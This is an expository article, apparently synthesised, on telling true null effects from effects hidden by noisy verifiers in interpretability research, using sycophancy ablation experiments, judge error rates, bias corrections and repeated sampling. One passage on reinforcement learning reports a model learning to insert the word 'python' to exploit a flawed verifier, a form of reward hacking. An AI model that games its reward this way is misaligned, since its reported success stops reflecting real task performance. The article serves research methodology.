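# Distinguishing Null Effects from Effects Hidden by Noise in Weak Verifier Signals

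## What a verifier is and why a weak signal is ambiguous

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network carry which information and how those parts produce its behaviour. Early work was largely manual. Researchers examined neurons one at a time and reported what they saw, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. By mid-2024 they were extracting far too many components to inspect by hand, from models with billions of parameters, so they now leave much of the checking to other language models and small statistical classifiers.

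A verifier is any imperfect procedure that scores whether a claim, an explanation or an intervention holds. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in verifying AI reasoning that also applies to interpretability. Human inspection earns trust but is expensive, while automatic checks scale easily but are "noisy and imperfect".

The imperfection matters most when the score barely moves. Suppose a researcher switches off a component that supposedly makes a model flatter its users, and the measured rate of flattery drops from 50% to 45%. The component may have nothing to do with flattery, in which case the drop is chance. Or it may matter a good deal, but the verifier makes too many mistakes to show it. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a work on modelling emotion in audio, describes the same problem in physiological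 data, where "failure of the measurement and absence of the effect produce the same number".

### Features, ablation and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each token at each layer, a long vector of numbers called activations. A feature is a property that the model represents in those numbers, usually as a direction: the further an activation points that way, the more strongly the feature is present. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, to pull the features apart. In the notation of Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, it turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector

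$$z = \sigma(hW_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

and then rebuilds $h$ as $zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$. Most entries of $z$ are zero for any given text. Entry $z_j$ gives the activity of feature $j$, and row $j$ of $W_{dec}$ gives its direction, $d_j$.

Steering intervenes on a feature by adding a multiple of its direction $d_j$ to the activation, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d_j$. Ablation removes the feature, for instance by subtracting the component of $h$ along $d_j$.

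Sun and colleagues used steering to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. They looked for features linked to the model treating its output as addressed to somebody. In one version of Google's Gemma 2, adding such a feature raised a score for emotional validation from 0.50 to 0.81, which is a clear change even without statistics. Adding the opposite feature reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers when challenged, from 0.755 to 0.735, and a change this small is difficult to distinguish from noise.

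### Judges, description scorers and probes

A judge is a language model that grades behaviour. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, uses one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this benchmark to models at successive stages of training. GPT-4o, the judge, answered yes-or-no questions about whether each reply validated the user's emotions, avoided direct guidance, and accepted the user's premise unchallenged. The score is the share of "yes" answers. To test a feature, a researcher collects replies with and without the feature ablated, has the judge grade both sets, and compares the shares.

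A description scorer checks a claim about meaning instead. It takes a description of a feature, usually written by another model, such as "male pronouns", and tries to predict from the description alone when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces the instructions for three versions of the task. In detection, the scorer receives several texts and returns 1 or 0 for each. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, it predicts a level of activity from 0 to 10. The autointerpretability score measures how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

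A probe is a small classifier trained directly on a model's activations. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), for example, trains a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features from exchanges labelled as sycophantic or not. People sometimes infer too much from a probe's accuracy, because activations may contain information that the model never uses. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts an earlier argument that probing accuracy is no evidence either way about whether the model uses the information.

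### The flattery experiment

In an invented experiment, a model flatters in 50% of its replies to some set of prompts, and ablating one feature lowers the true rate to 40%. Any developer worried about flattery would want to know about a 10-point drop. The researcher cannot see these true rates. She has 200 independent responses from each arm of the experiment (the normal model and the ablated one) and a judge that labels every response once.

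The judge has a sensitivity of 0.75, meaning that it flags three quarters of the flattering replies, and a specificity of 0.75, meaning that it clears three quarters of the others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate that such a judge reports on average. With $\theta$ for the true rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity,

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

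For the normal model this gives 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 50%. For the ablated model it gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 45%. Even without sampling noise, the true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5, because it is multiplied by the judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0.5 here. In practice she would not know the judge's two error rates either, and would have to estimate them from a calibration set of responses with known answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does.

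Then comes chance. Another 200 responses per arm would give a somewhat different gap, and the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data. For a difference between two independent rates it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5 points. So the average result is a gap of 5 points with a standard error of 5 points, and a real 10-point effect looks like nothing.

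A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of roughly −5 to 15 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the value that unlimited data would give. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two arms did not differ at all. Here it is about 0.32, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

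The threshold protects against only one of two errors. A type I error is a false alarm: the experimenter announces an effect where none exists. The convention holds this to 5% as long as the verifier treats both arms alike. A type II error is a miss, and nothing in the convention limits it. An experiment's chance of avoiding a miss is its power, and in the flattery experiment it is only about one in six. The judge is not the only culprit, by the way. With a flawless judge and the same 200 responses per arm, the researcher would still miss the effect nearly half the time. (Kiyani and colleagues use "type I" and "type II" for wrong verdicts on single responses. Those are the judge's mistakes, and they should not be confused with the experiment's.)

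A verifier can miss many real effects while rarely raising false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't make a null result reliable. *Excess Separability* (2026) illustrates this with a method that probes activations for signs that a model trained on a benchmark's questions. The method needs a baseline, which the analyst builds by splitting reference data on a chosen variable. It caught planted effects 82.5% of the time with a well-chosen variable and 45% of the time with a loosely related one, while the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5% throughout.

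### Why "not significant" does not mean "absent"

Medical researchers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" whenever its p-value exceeded 0.05. Their example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. With 100, it had a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference that doctors cared about existed. The investigators nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

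This mistake long delayed recognition of the value of streptokinase. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack, mostly with this drug. Only five of the trials had reached significance, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Nine years after describing this case, Altman and Bland (2004) discussed the same mistake in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*. In one trial, investigators had dismissed an operation as ineffective, although their confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

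Interpretability researchers have one advantage over the doctors, because another thousand model responses usually cost little. But it is just as bad for them to infer "no effect" from "not significant", and using a verifier adds a way to miss real effects that counting deaths does not.

### States of the world and verdicts on the evidence

A null effect is a true effect of zero, or one too small to matter. A masked effect is a real effect, large enough to matter, that the measurement fails to show. Both terms describe what is true, rather than what a researcher can conclude from the data. She never observes either effect directly, and she should expect a weak score from both.

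What she can reach is a verdict, and for that she needs the confidence interval and a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, which she should fix before seeing the data. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) classifies clinical trials in this way, by where the interval lies relative to zero and to the smallest important difference, and argues that the p-value alone cannot do the job. The verdicts are:

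- Effect detected: the interval excludes zero.
- Bounded null: the whole interval lies inside the margin, so the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.
- Unresolved result: the interval contains both zero and effects that would matter.

An interval can also exclude zero and still lie entirely inside the margin. The effect then exists but is too small to matter, so the useful conclusion is a bounded null.

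The flattery experiment is unresolved for any sensible margin. The list of verdicts does not include "masked effect" because a masked effect and a null effect would produce much the same weak score, and telling them apart takes a better measurement.

Real cases look much like the invented one. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests warnings for AI agents whose software tools have failed without an error message. In one control, the agents completed 40 of 114 tasks with a warning localised to the failure and 43 with generic advice to be careful. The difference is −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −11.4 to 6.1. That interval is consistent with no difference, but also with a loss of 10 points, so the paper does not treat this or its other null controls as evidence of equivalence.

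A coarse measurement can hide an effect even when there is no noise. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes such a case. When a model always outputs its most probable next token, an intervention can shift the probabilities without changing which token is most probable. The text is then identical, so the measured effect on it is exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh therefore does not count an exact zero in the text as evidence of equivalence, and concludes only that a mechanism is "not established" when a test of it fails.

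### When the verifier produces the signal

So far the judge has made the same mistakes in both arms. Errors like these, which do not depend on the condition being scored, are verifier noise. Verifier bias consists of errors that favour one condition over the other and so shift the measured difference. It can produce a signal where there is no effect or cancel a real one.

Warmth is an obvious candidate for such a bias in sycophancy judges. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, objects that ELEPHANT's validation scorer responds to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Suppose that ablating the feature makes the model colder but doesn't change how often it flatters. The judge then sees fewer warm, honest replies that it could misclassify as flattery, so its specificity in the ablated arm rises, say from 0.75 to 0.85. The measured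 flattery rate is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 45%, the same as after a real 10-point drop.

| What is true | True flattery, normal and ablated | Judge's specificity, normal and ablated | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect, no bias | 50%, 40% | 0.75, 0.75 | 50%, 45% |
| No effect, biased judge | 50%, 50% | 0.75, 0.85 | 50%, 45% |
| No effect, no bias | 50%, 50% | 0.75, 0.75 | 50%, 50% |
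| Real effect, biased judge | 50%, 40% | 0.75, 0.67 | 50%, 50% |

Even with no effect and no bias, chance would produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction in about a third of experiments. Collecting more responses would reduce this chance variation, but it would not separate the first two rows of the table, because their averages are the same. The same concern applies to comparisons between methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) asks whether the language-model judge in AxBench, a benchmark for steering, might favour some steering methods in a way that human raters would not.

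A probe can itself create a signal by learning a shortcut. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes on six models for a task about the colours of objects. In every model, the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which labels were common. Control probes, which should find no real task structure, matched or beat the real ones in all six models, and the paper withdrew what would have been six positive findings.

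With description scorers, the problem can be in the test items. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The site's active examples are 17-token windows cut around the point of strongest activity, so the most active token is nearly always the ninth. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language-model scorers, which used the descriptions, reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969. The language models may not use this shortcut, since they rarely followed the mark in the few items (16 per scorer) where its position disagreed with the right answer.

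## How verifier errors change the size of a measured effect

In the flattery experiment, the judge halved the true difference between the arms. To see why, collect the terms in $\theta$ in the formula for the rate that a judge reports:

$$p = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0) = J\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

The last term is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, this term is the same too, and it disappears when the researcher subtracts one arm from the other:

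$$p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{ablated}} = J\,(\theta_{\text{normal}} - \theta_{\text{ablated}}).$$

J is also the judge's chance of flagging a flattering reply (here 0.75) minus its chance of flagging an honest one (0.25). So if ablation turns 20 flattering replies out of 200 into honest ones, the expected number of flags falls by only 10.

A verifier with a J of 0 gives the same measured rate whatever the true rate is, and one with a negative J reverses the direction of every effect. High accuracy doesn't rule out these problems. If 5% of replies are flattering, a judge that labels every reply as not flattering is 95% accurate but has a J of 0.

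Values of J near 0.5 occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) brings together 58 studies of verifier errors in the training of language models. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50, the same as the invented judge's.

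### Correcting for the judge's errors

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges by solving the equation above for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat J}.$$

The hats mark estimates. The formula subtracts the judge's false-positive rate from the reported rate and divides the result by J. In the flattery experiment, it corrects the average reported rates of 50% and 45% to 50% and 40%. When both arms have the same error rates, the difference between them can be corrected by dividing it by J.

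The division also applies to the standard error. The estimated gap grows from 5 points to 10, its standard error grows from 5 to 10, and the 95% interval widens from roughly [−5, 15] to roughly [−10, 30]. The estimate is still one standard error from zero, so the p-value is still about 0.32. The correction restores the size of the effect, on average, but adds no evidence that the effect exists. These figures assume that the researcher knows J exactly, and uncertainty about J widens the interval further.

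The correction matters most when claiming a bounded null. Suppose that effects on real flattery under 5 points are too small to matter, and that a larger experiment with the same judge gives an uncorrected interval from −1 to 4 points. That interval is inside the margin, but the corrected interval, in units of real flattery, runs from −2 to 8, so the result is unresolved. A researcher who compares raw judge scores with a margin in real units will declare bounded nulls too easily, and this problem gets worse as the judge gets weaker.

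When J is small, the correction is almost useless. With a J of 0.1, it increases a standard error of 5 points to 50. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a finding from veterinary epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one, because the added variance outweighs the bias the correction removes.

Poor estimates of the error rates can also produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one set of films, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With $\hat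 p = 0$ the numerator is $\hat q_0 - 1$, which cannot be positive, so the formula recovers no defects. If a judge flags nothing in either arm of an experiment, the measured difference is zero and stays zero after division by J.

### Graded scores

Many verifiers return a score instead of a yes/no verdict. If each score is the true value plus independent noise that averages zero, the noise does not shrink the expected difference between the arms' mean scores. Errors in yes/no verdicts can shrink the difference between arms, because a wrong verdict always removes a flag from a flattering reply or adds one to an honest reply.

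Noise does make graded scores more spread out, so it shrinks any measure of effect that is relative to the spread. The usual example is a correlation. Call the reliability of a measurement the share of its variance that comes from real differences and not from noise. Independent noise leaves the covariance of two measurements alone but inflates both variances, so

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}.$$

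Charles Spearman published this result in 1904. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies it to software changes that a company scores offline and then tests on its users. In his example, the reliabilities are 0.8 for the offline effects and 0.5 for the effects on users, so a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The correlation itself falls from 0.77 to 0.49. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher tests whether features with high autointerpretability scores also steer the model better, because she measures both with noise.

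The formula can also show that noise does not explain a weak correlation. Schultzberg used 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had tested alternative headlines, and had a language model rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could have removed only about a third of the squared correlation. The corrected squared correlation was still only 0.023. The underlying relationship in the pooled data was therefore weak, which is not very surprising because clarity and clicks are different things. His samples for particular kinds of headline, with 9 to 27 experiments each, were too small to show whether the relationship was stronger for some of them.

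Researchers often turn graded scores into yes/no verdicts, which discards information. Suppose a judge rates flattery from 0 to 10, the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, and ablation lowers the mean from 5.4 to 5.0. With 200 responses per arm, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.2, so an average result is two standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.046. If scores above 5 count as flattery, the shares are 58% and 50%, and the p-value rises to about 0.11. With a cut-off of 8, the shares are 9.7% and 6.7%, and the p-value is about 0.27. The effect is the same each time, but a cut-off of 5 treats a 5.1 like a 9.5, and a cut-off of 8 treats a 7.9 like a 1. For normal scores, the loss is smallest when the cut-off is in the middle, and even then it is equivalent to discarding about 36% of the responses.

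Kiyani and colleagues show that when a decision needs a verdict, the best policy for a calibrated score is to use two cut-offs and send everything between them to a stronger check, such as a human. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the responses that get 0.7 are correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because a verifier that scores every response with the overall fraction of correct responses is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one arm from another.

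### Error rates that differ between arms

So far the verifier has had the same error rates in both arms, and noise could only shrink the average effect. Once the rates differ, the measured effect can be too large, or have the wrong sign. Schultzberg gives the general formula. Write $\Delta$ for the true change from the normal arm to the ablated one, $J_0$ for the judge's J in the normal arm, and $\theta_1$ for the true rate in the ablated arm. If ablation changes the judge's sensitivity by $\eta_e$ and its specificity by $\eta_p$, the measured change is on average

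$$J_0\,\Delta + \eta_e\,\theta_1 - \eta_p\,(1-\theta_1).$$

The first term is the familiar shrinkage. The other two are verifier bias, and they remain even when $\Delta$ is zero.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a feature makes a model abandon correct answers when a user objects. She raises objections and has a judge decide whether the model's final answer is correct. The normal model is correct 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. Ablating the feature also makes the text less fluent, which the judge penalizes, so it accepts only 80% of the ablated model's correct answers and rejects 85% of its wrong ones.

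| True correctness, normal and ablated | Average report | Measured change | Change with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 62%, 54% | −8 | 0 |
| 60%, 70% | 62%, 60.5% | −1.5 | +7 |
| 60%, 50% | 62%, 47.5% | −14.5 | −7 |

In the first row, removing the feature has no real effect but appears to do harm. In the second, the feature does what she suspected and removing it helps by 10 points, but the report shows a slight decline that she would probably dismiss as noise. The bias would completely cancel a true improvement of about 12 points. In the third row, the bias exaggerates a real loss.

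The judge's J hardly changes in this example, from 0.70 to 0.65, so comparing J between arms is not enough. If sensitivity fell by 10 points and specificity rose by 10, J would stay the same but the measured rate would drop by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore treats similar values of J as necessary, but not sufficient, for using one set of error rates in both arms.

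Even small differences in a judge's error rates between two versions can matter when the effect is small. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge with a J of 0.85 is three percentage points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, which turns a real improvement of 2 points into a measured loss of 0.25 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which a judge's verdicts reversed the true ranking of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates worsened the estimate to −33 points, and the interval still excluded zero. On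 mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, but the raw verdicts still showed a significant gap of 4.6 points.

One remedy is to label some responses from each arm and estimate the error rates separately. For biology, this removed the confident but wrong estimate but left an interval from −64 to 53 points. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust the resulting estimate, giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. Its estimate of 14.9 points had the right sign but was about three times too large. When a judge is this poor on one of the arms, it is better to weaken the claim or find another judge.

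In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it graded. Its net bias was −0.041 on that model's titles and −0.039 on the others', and it never saw which model had produced a title. This is reassuring about favouritism, but net bias is the balance of false positives against false negatives, so error rates can differ even when net bias is the same.

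### Selecting the significant results

Equal error rates shrink the estimate on average, but researchers tend to screen hundreds of features and report only the ones that reach significance.

The flattery experiment has a standard error of 5 points, so a gap has to be about 9.8 points to be significant, nearly twice the 5 points that unlimited data would show. The significant results in the right direction average about 12 points, and dividing by J raises this to about 25, although the true effect is 10. Replication Index's *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) makes the same point about Spearman's correction, which inflates estimates even more if researchers apply it after selecting for significance.

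*Measurement error and the replication crisis* (Loken and Gelman, 2017) focuses on selection and rejects the assumption that measurement error always reduces effect sizes. Loken and Gelman accept that it does when there is little noise. But in a passage quoted in Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023), they claim that it increases them when noise is high and results are selected for significance.

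Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) disputes their claim, objecting that their simulation confuses measurement error with sampling error and that measurement error alone still shrinks estimates. The flattery experiment supports this. With a flawless judge and the same 200 responses per arm, the significant gaps would average about 14 points, compared with 12 for the noisy judge. So selecting significant results inflates the measured gap here, while the judge's errors still reduce it. Part of the disagreement is over the word "noise", which Gelman defines in Retraction Watch's *Why traditional statistics are often “counterproductive to research the human sciences”* (2017) to include the variability of small samples as well as poor instruments.

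On either view, if someone screening features repeats the experiment on a feature that showed a 12-point gap, the repeat will show a gap of about 5 points on average and will usually miss significance. The original finding will seem to have failed to replicate, even though the feature has a real 10-point effect. Gelman (2017) recommends reporting all results instead of selecting on significance, which would let readers see the small and large estimates together.

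### The same factor in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train language models with automatic verifiers have arrived at J independently of the epidemiologists' problem. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The verifier's errors therefore affect what the model learns. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the expected noisy reward $\tilde R$ in terms of the correct one $R^*$ as

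$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0,$$

where $\rho_0$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate. The slope is J.

Their derivation assumes that the verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on the question or the wording. It also assumes that, given correctness, the verifier's errors are independent of the randomness in the model's sampling. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same factor while letting the error rates vary from question to question. Two answers to the same question must still have the same error rates if both are correct or both are incorrect. This corresponds to equal error rates in the two arms of an experiment.

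Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extend this argument in *Rate or Fate?*. Correct answers earn an average reward of $1-\rho_1$ and wrong ones earn $\rho_0$, so the gap is $J = 1-\rho_1-\rho_0$. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ within a group of answers, so the gap becomes $J/\sigma$. The model improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its performance switched from improvement to decline where $J$ crossed zero.

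Cai and colleagues note that correcting the rewards before dividing by $\sigma$ leaves the training update unchanged, because the division cancels the correction. Rescaling noisy rewards adds no information, just as dividing an estimate and its standard error by J in the Rogan–Gladen correction leaves the p-value unchanged.

J alone does not determine the size of the measured effect, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. They also describe an experiment in which one model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points with completely random rewards, for which J is zero, and by 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the score rose with random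 rewards, and some suspect that the model had seen the benchmark before.

The assumptions fail more seriously when errors depend on the wording of an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The initial error rates would not have predicted this, because training changed how often the error occurred. Something similar can happen without training. A researcher who tries many steering strengths and keeps the one that the judge scores highest may be selecting for whatever wording the judge gets wrong.

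## What repeated sampling can and cannot average out

A researcher with an unresolved result in the flattery experiment could collect more data in four ways: use more prompts, generate more responses to each prompt, have the judge grade each response several times, or add other judges. Each reduces some errors but not others, so she could make five times as many judge calls and learn nothing new.

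### The variance of a measured difference

Suppose she gives both arms the same $n$ prompts, generates $m$ responses per prompt in each arm, and has each of $v$ judges grade every response $k$ times. She averages the grades in each arm and subtracts one average from the other. The variance of this difference $D$, which is the square of its standard error, is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_R^2}{nm} + \frac{2\sigma_C^2}{nmvk} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{v}.$$

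| Term | What varies | What divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, $\sigma_P^2$ | Ablation has a larger effect on some prompts than on others | Prompts |
| Responses, $\sigma_R^2$ | The model answers the same prompt differently each time | Prompts × responses |
| Calls, $\sigma_C^2$ | A judge grades the same response differently each time | Prompts × responses × judges × calls |
| Verifiers, $\sigma_V^2$ | Some judges report a larger effect than others | Judges |

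The factors of 2 appear because responses and calls vary in both arms. More prompts reduce every term except the verifier term, while more calls per response reduce only the call term. If a judge makes the same mistake about a response on every call, that mistake belongs to the response term, so more responses will average it out but more calls will not.

Some variation cancels before the formula is applied. If one judge is stricter than another but equally strict in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other removes the difference in strictness. It also removes differences in how much flattery the prompts draw, provided both arms use the same prompts. Verifier bias shared by all the judges doesn't appear in the formula either, but repeated sampling doesn't remove it.

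### Prompts and responses

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much of the noise in benchmark scores comes from the choice of questions and how much from the model's varying answers. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is a model's score on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]] + \mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]].$$

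The first part of this sum, which Wang calls data variance, exists because some questions are harder than others. The rest is prediction variance, which exists because the model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several answers per question reduces the prediction variance, but only adding more questions reduces the data variance.

Comparing two models on the same questions is easier than this suggests, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the data variance cancels. Wang computed the variance of the difference for every pair of models with results on the same benchmark, covering more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy and $N$ is the number of questions,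 so a reader can estimate it from a published score. In most paired comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise, so averaging more answers per question can help a lot.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score of a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 6 points if the analyst ignores that both answered the same problems, so it must reach 11 points to be significant.

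| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together than separately, because each removes noise that the other leaves behind. Suppose that in the flattery experiment, half of the 200 prompts draw flattery 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and that ablation lowers both rates by 10 points. With one response per prompt, giving both arms the same prompts only reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.8 points. With ten responses per prompt, the standard error is 2.1 points if the arms use different prompts and 1.5 if they share them.

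Wang's benchmarks score correctness, and the analysis does not separate out a judge's errors. Enough averaging also makes a trivial difference statistically significant, such as 60% against 61% accuracy in one of Wang's examples, so the comparison still needs a margin for how large a difference matters.

A common mistake is to repeat the whole experiment on the same prompts and report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the variation between prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where AI agents work on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of those tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing included the variation between tasks and between the programs that run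 the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Repeated calls to one judge

In the flattery experiment, the judge misjudges a quarter of the responses. Suppose its errors are independent across calls, so that each call has a 25% chance of error whatever the response. Then about three quarters of the variance in the original experiment is call noise, which the experimenter can reduce by running the judge on each response several times and averaging the results.

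She can combine repeated verdicts by majority vote. If $q$ is the chance that one call is right, a majority of three calls is right with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

With $q = 0.75$ this is 0.84, so sensitivity and specificity both rise to 0.84 and J rises from 0.50 to 0.69. With five votes J reaches 0.79. The average measured gap grows from 5 points to 6.9 and then 7.9, while its standard error stays at about 5.

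Alternatively, she can average the verdicts, so that a response flagged by two of three calls scores 0.67. This leaves J at 0.50 and the average gap at 5 points, but reduces the standard error to 3.5 points with three calls and 3.1 with five. Significance depends on the ratio of the gap to its standard error, which is almost the same with either method. It is about 1.4 with three calls and 1.6 with five, compared with 1.0 for a single call. With unlimited calls, both methods would reach 2.0, the ratio a flawless judge would give on the same 200 responses.

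Five calls on each of 200 responses make 1,000 calls per arm. If she used those calls to grade 1,000 different responses once each, the ratio would be 2.2. Repeated calls are therefore useful mainly when new responses are expensive or when she needs a reliable verdict on each response.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

All of this assumes that the judge's errors are independent across calls. If the judge instead mislabels the same quarter of the responses every time, all five calls on a response return the same label. Voting then leaves J at 0.50, averaging leaves the standard error at 5 points, and the 800 extra calls she paid for in each arm add no information.

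Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, analyses the cases in between. Suppose each response has its own probability of being judged correctly on a single call. Voting over repeated calls moves the chance of a correct verdict towards 1 if that probability is above one half, and towards 0 if it is below. The table applies this to four hypothetical judges, each of which is right 75% of the time on a single call, whether the reply is flattering or honest.

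| Pattern of errors | J, one call | Three votes | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of error on every response | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Always wrong on one response in eight, wrong a seventh of the time on the rest | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Right 95% of the time on two thirds of responses, 35% on the rest | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Always wrong on a quarter of responses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

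In the third row, voting eventually does harm, because the hard responses that single calls tend to misjudge end up always misjudged. Averaging is safer. With unlimited calls, it would keep the average gap at 5 points and cut the standard error to 3.8, whereas voting would shrink the gap to 3.3 points and leave the standard error at 5.

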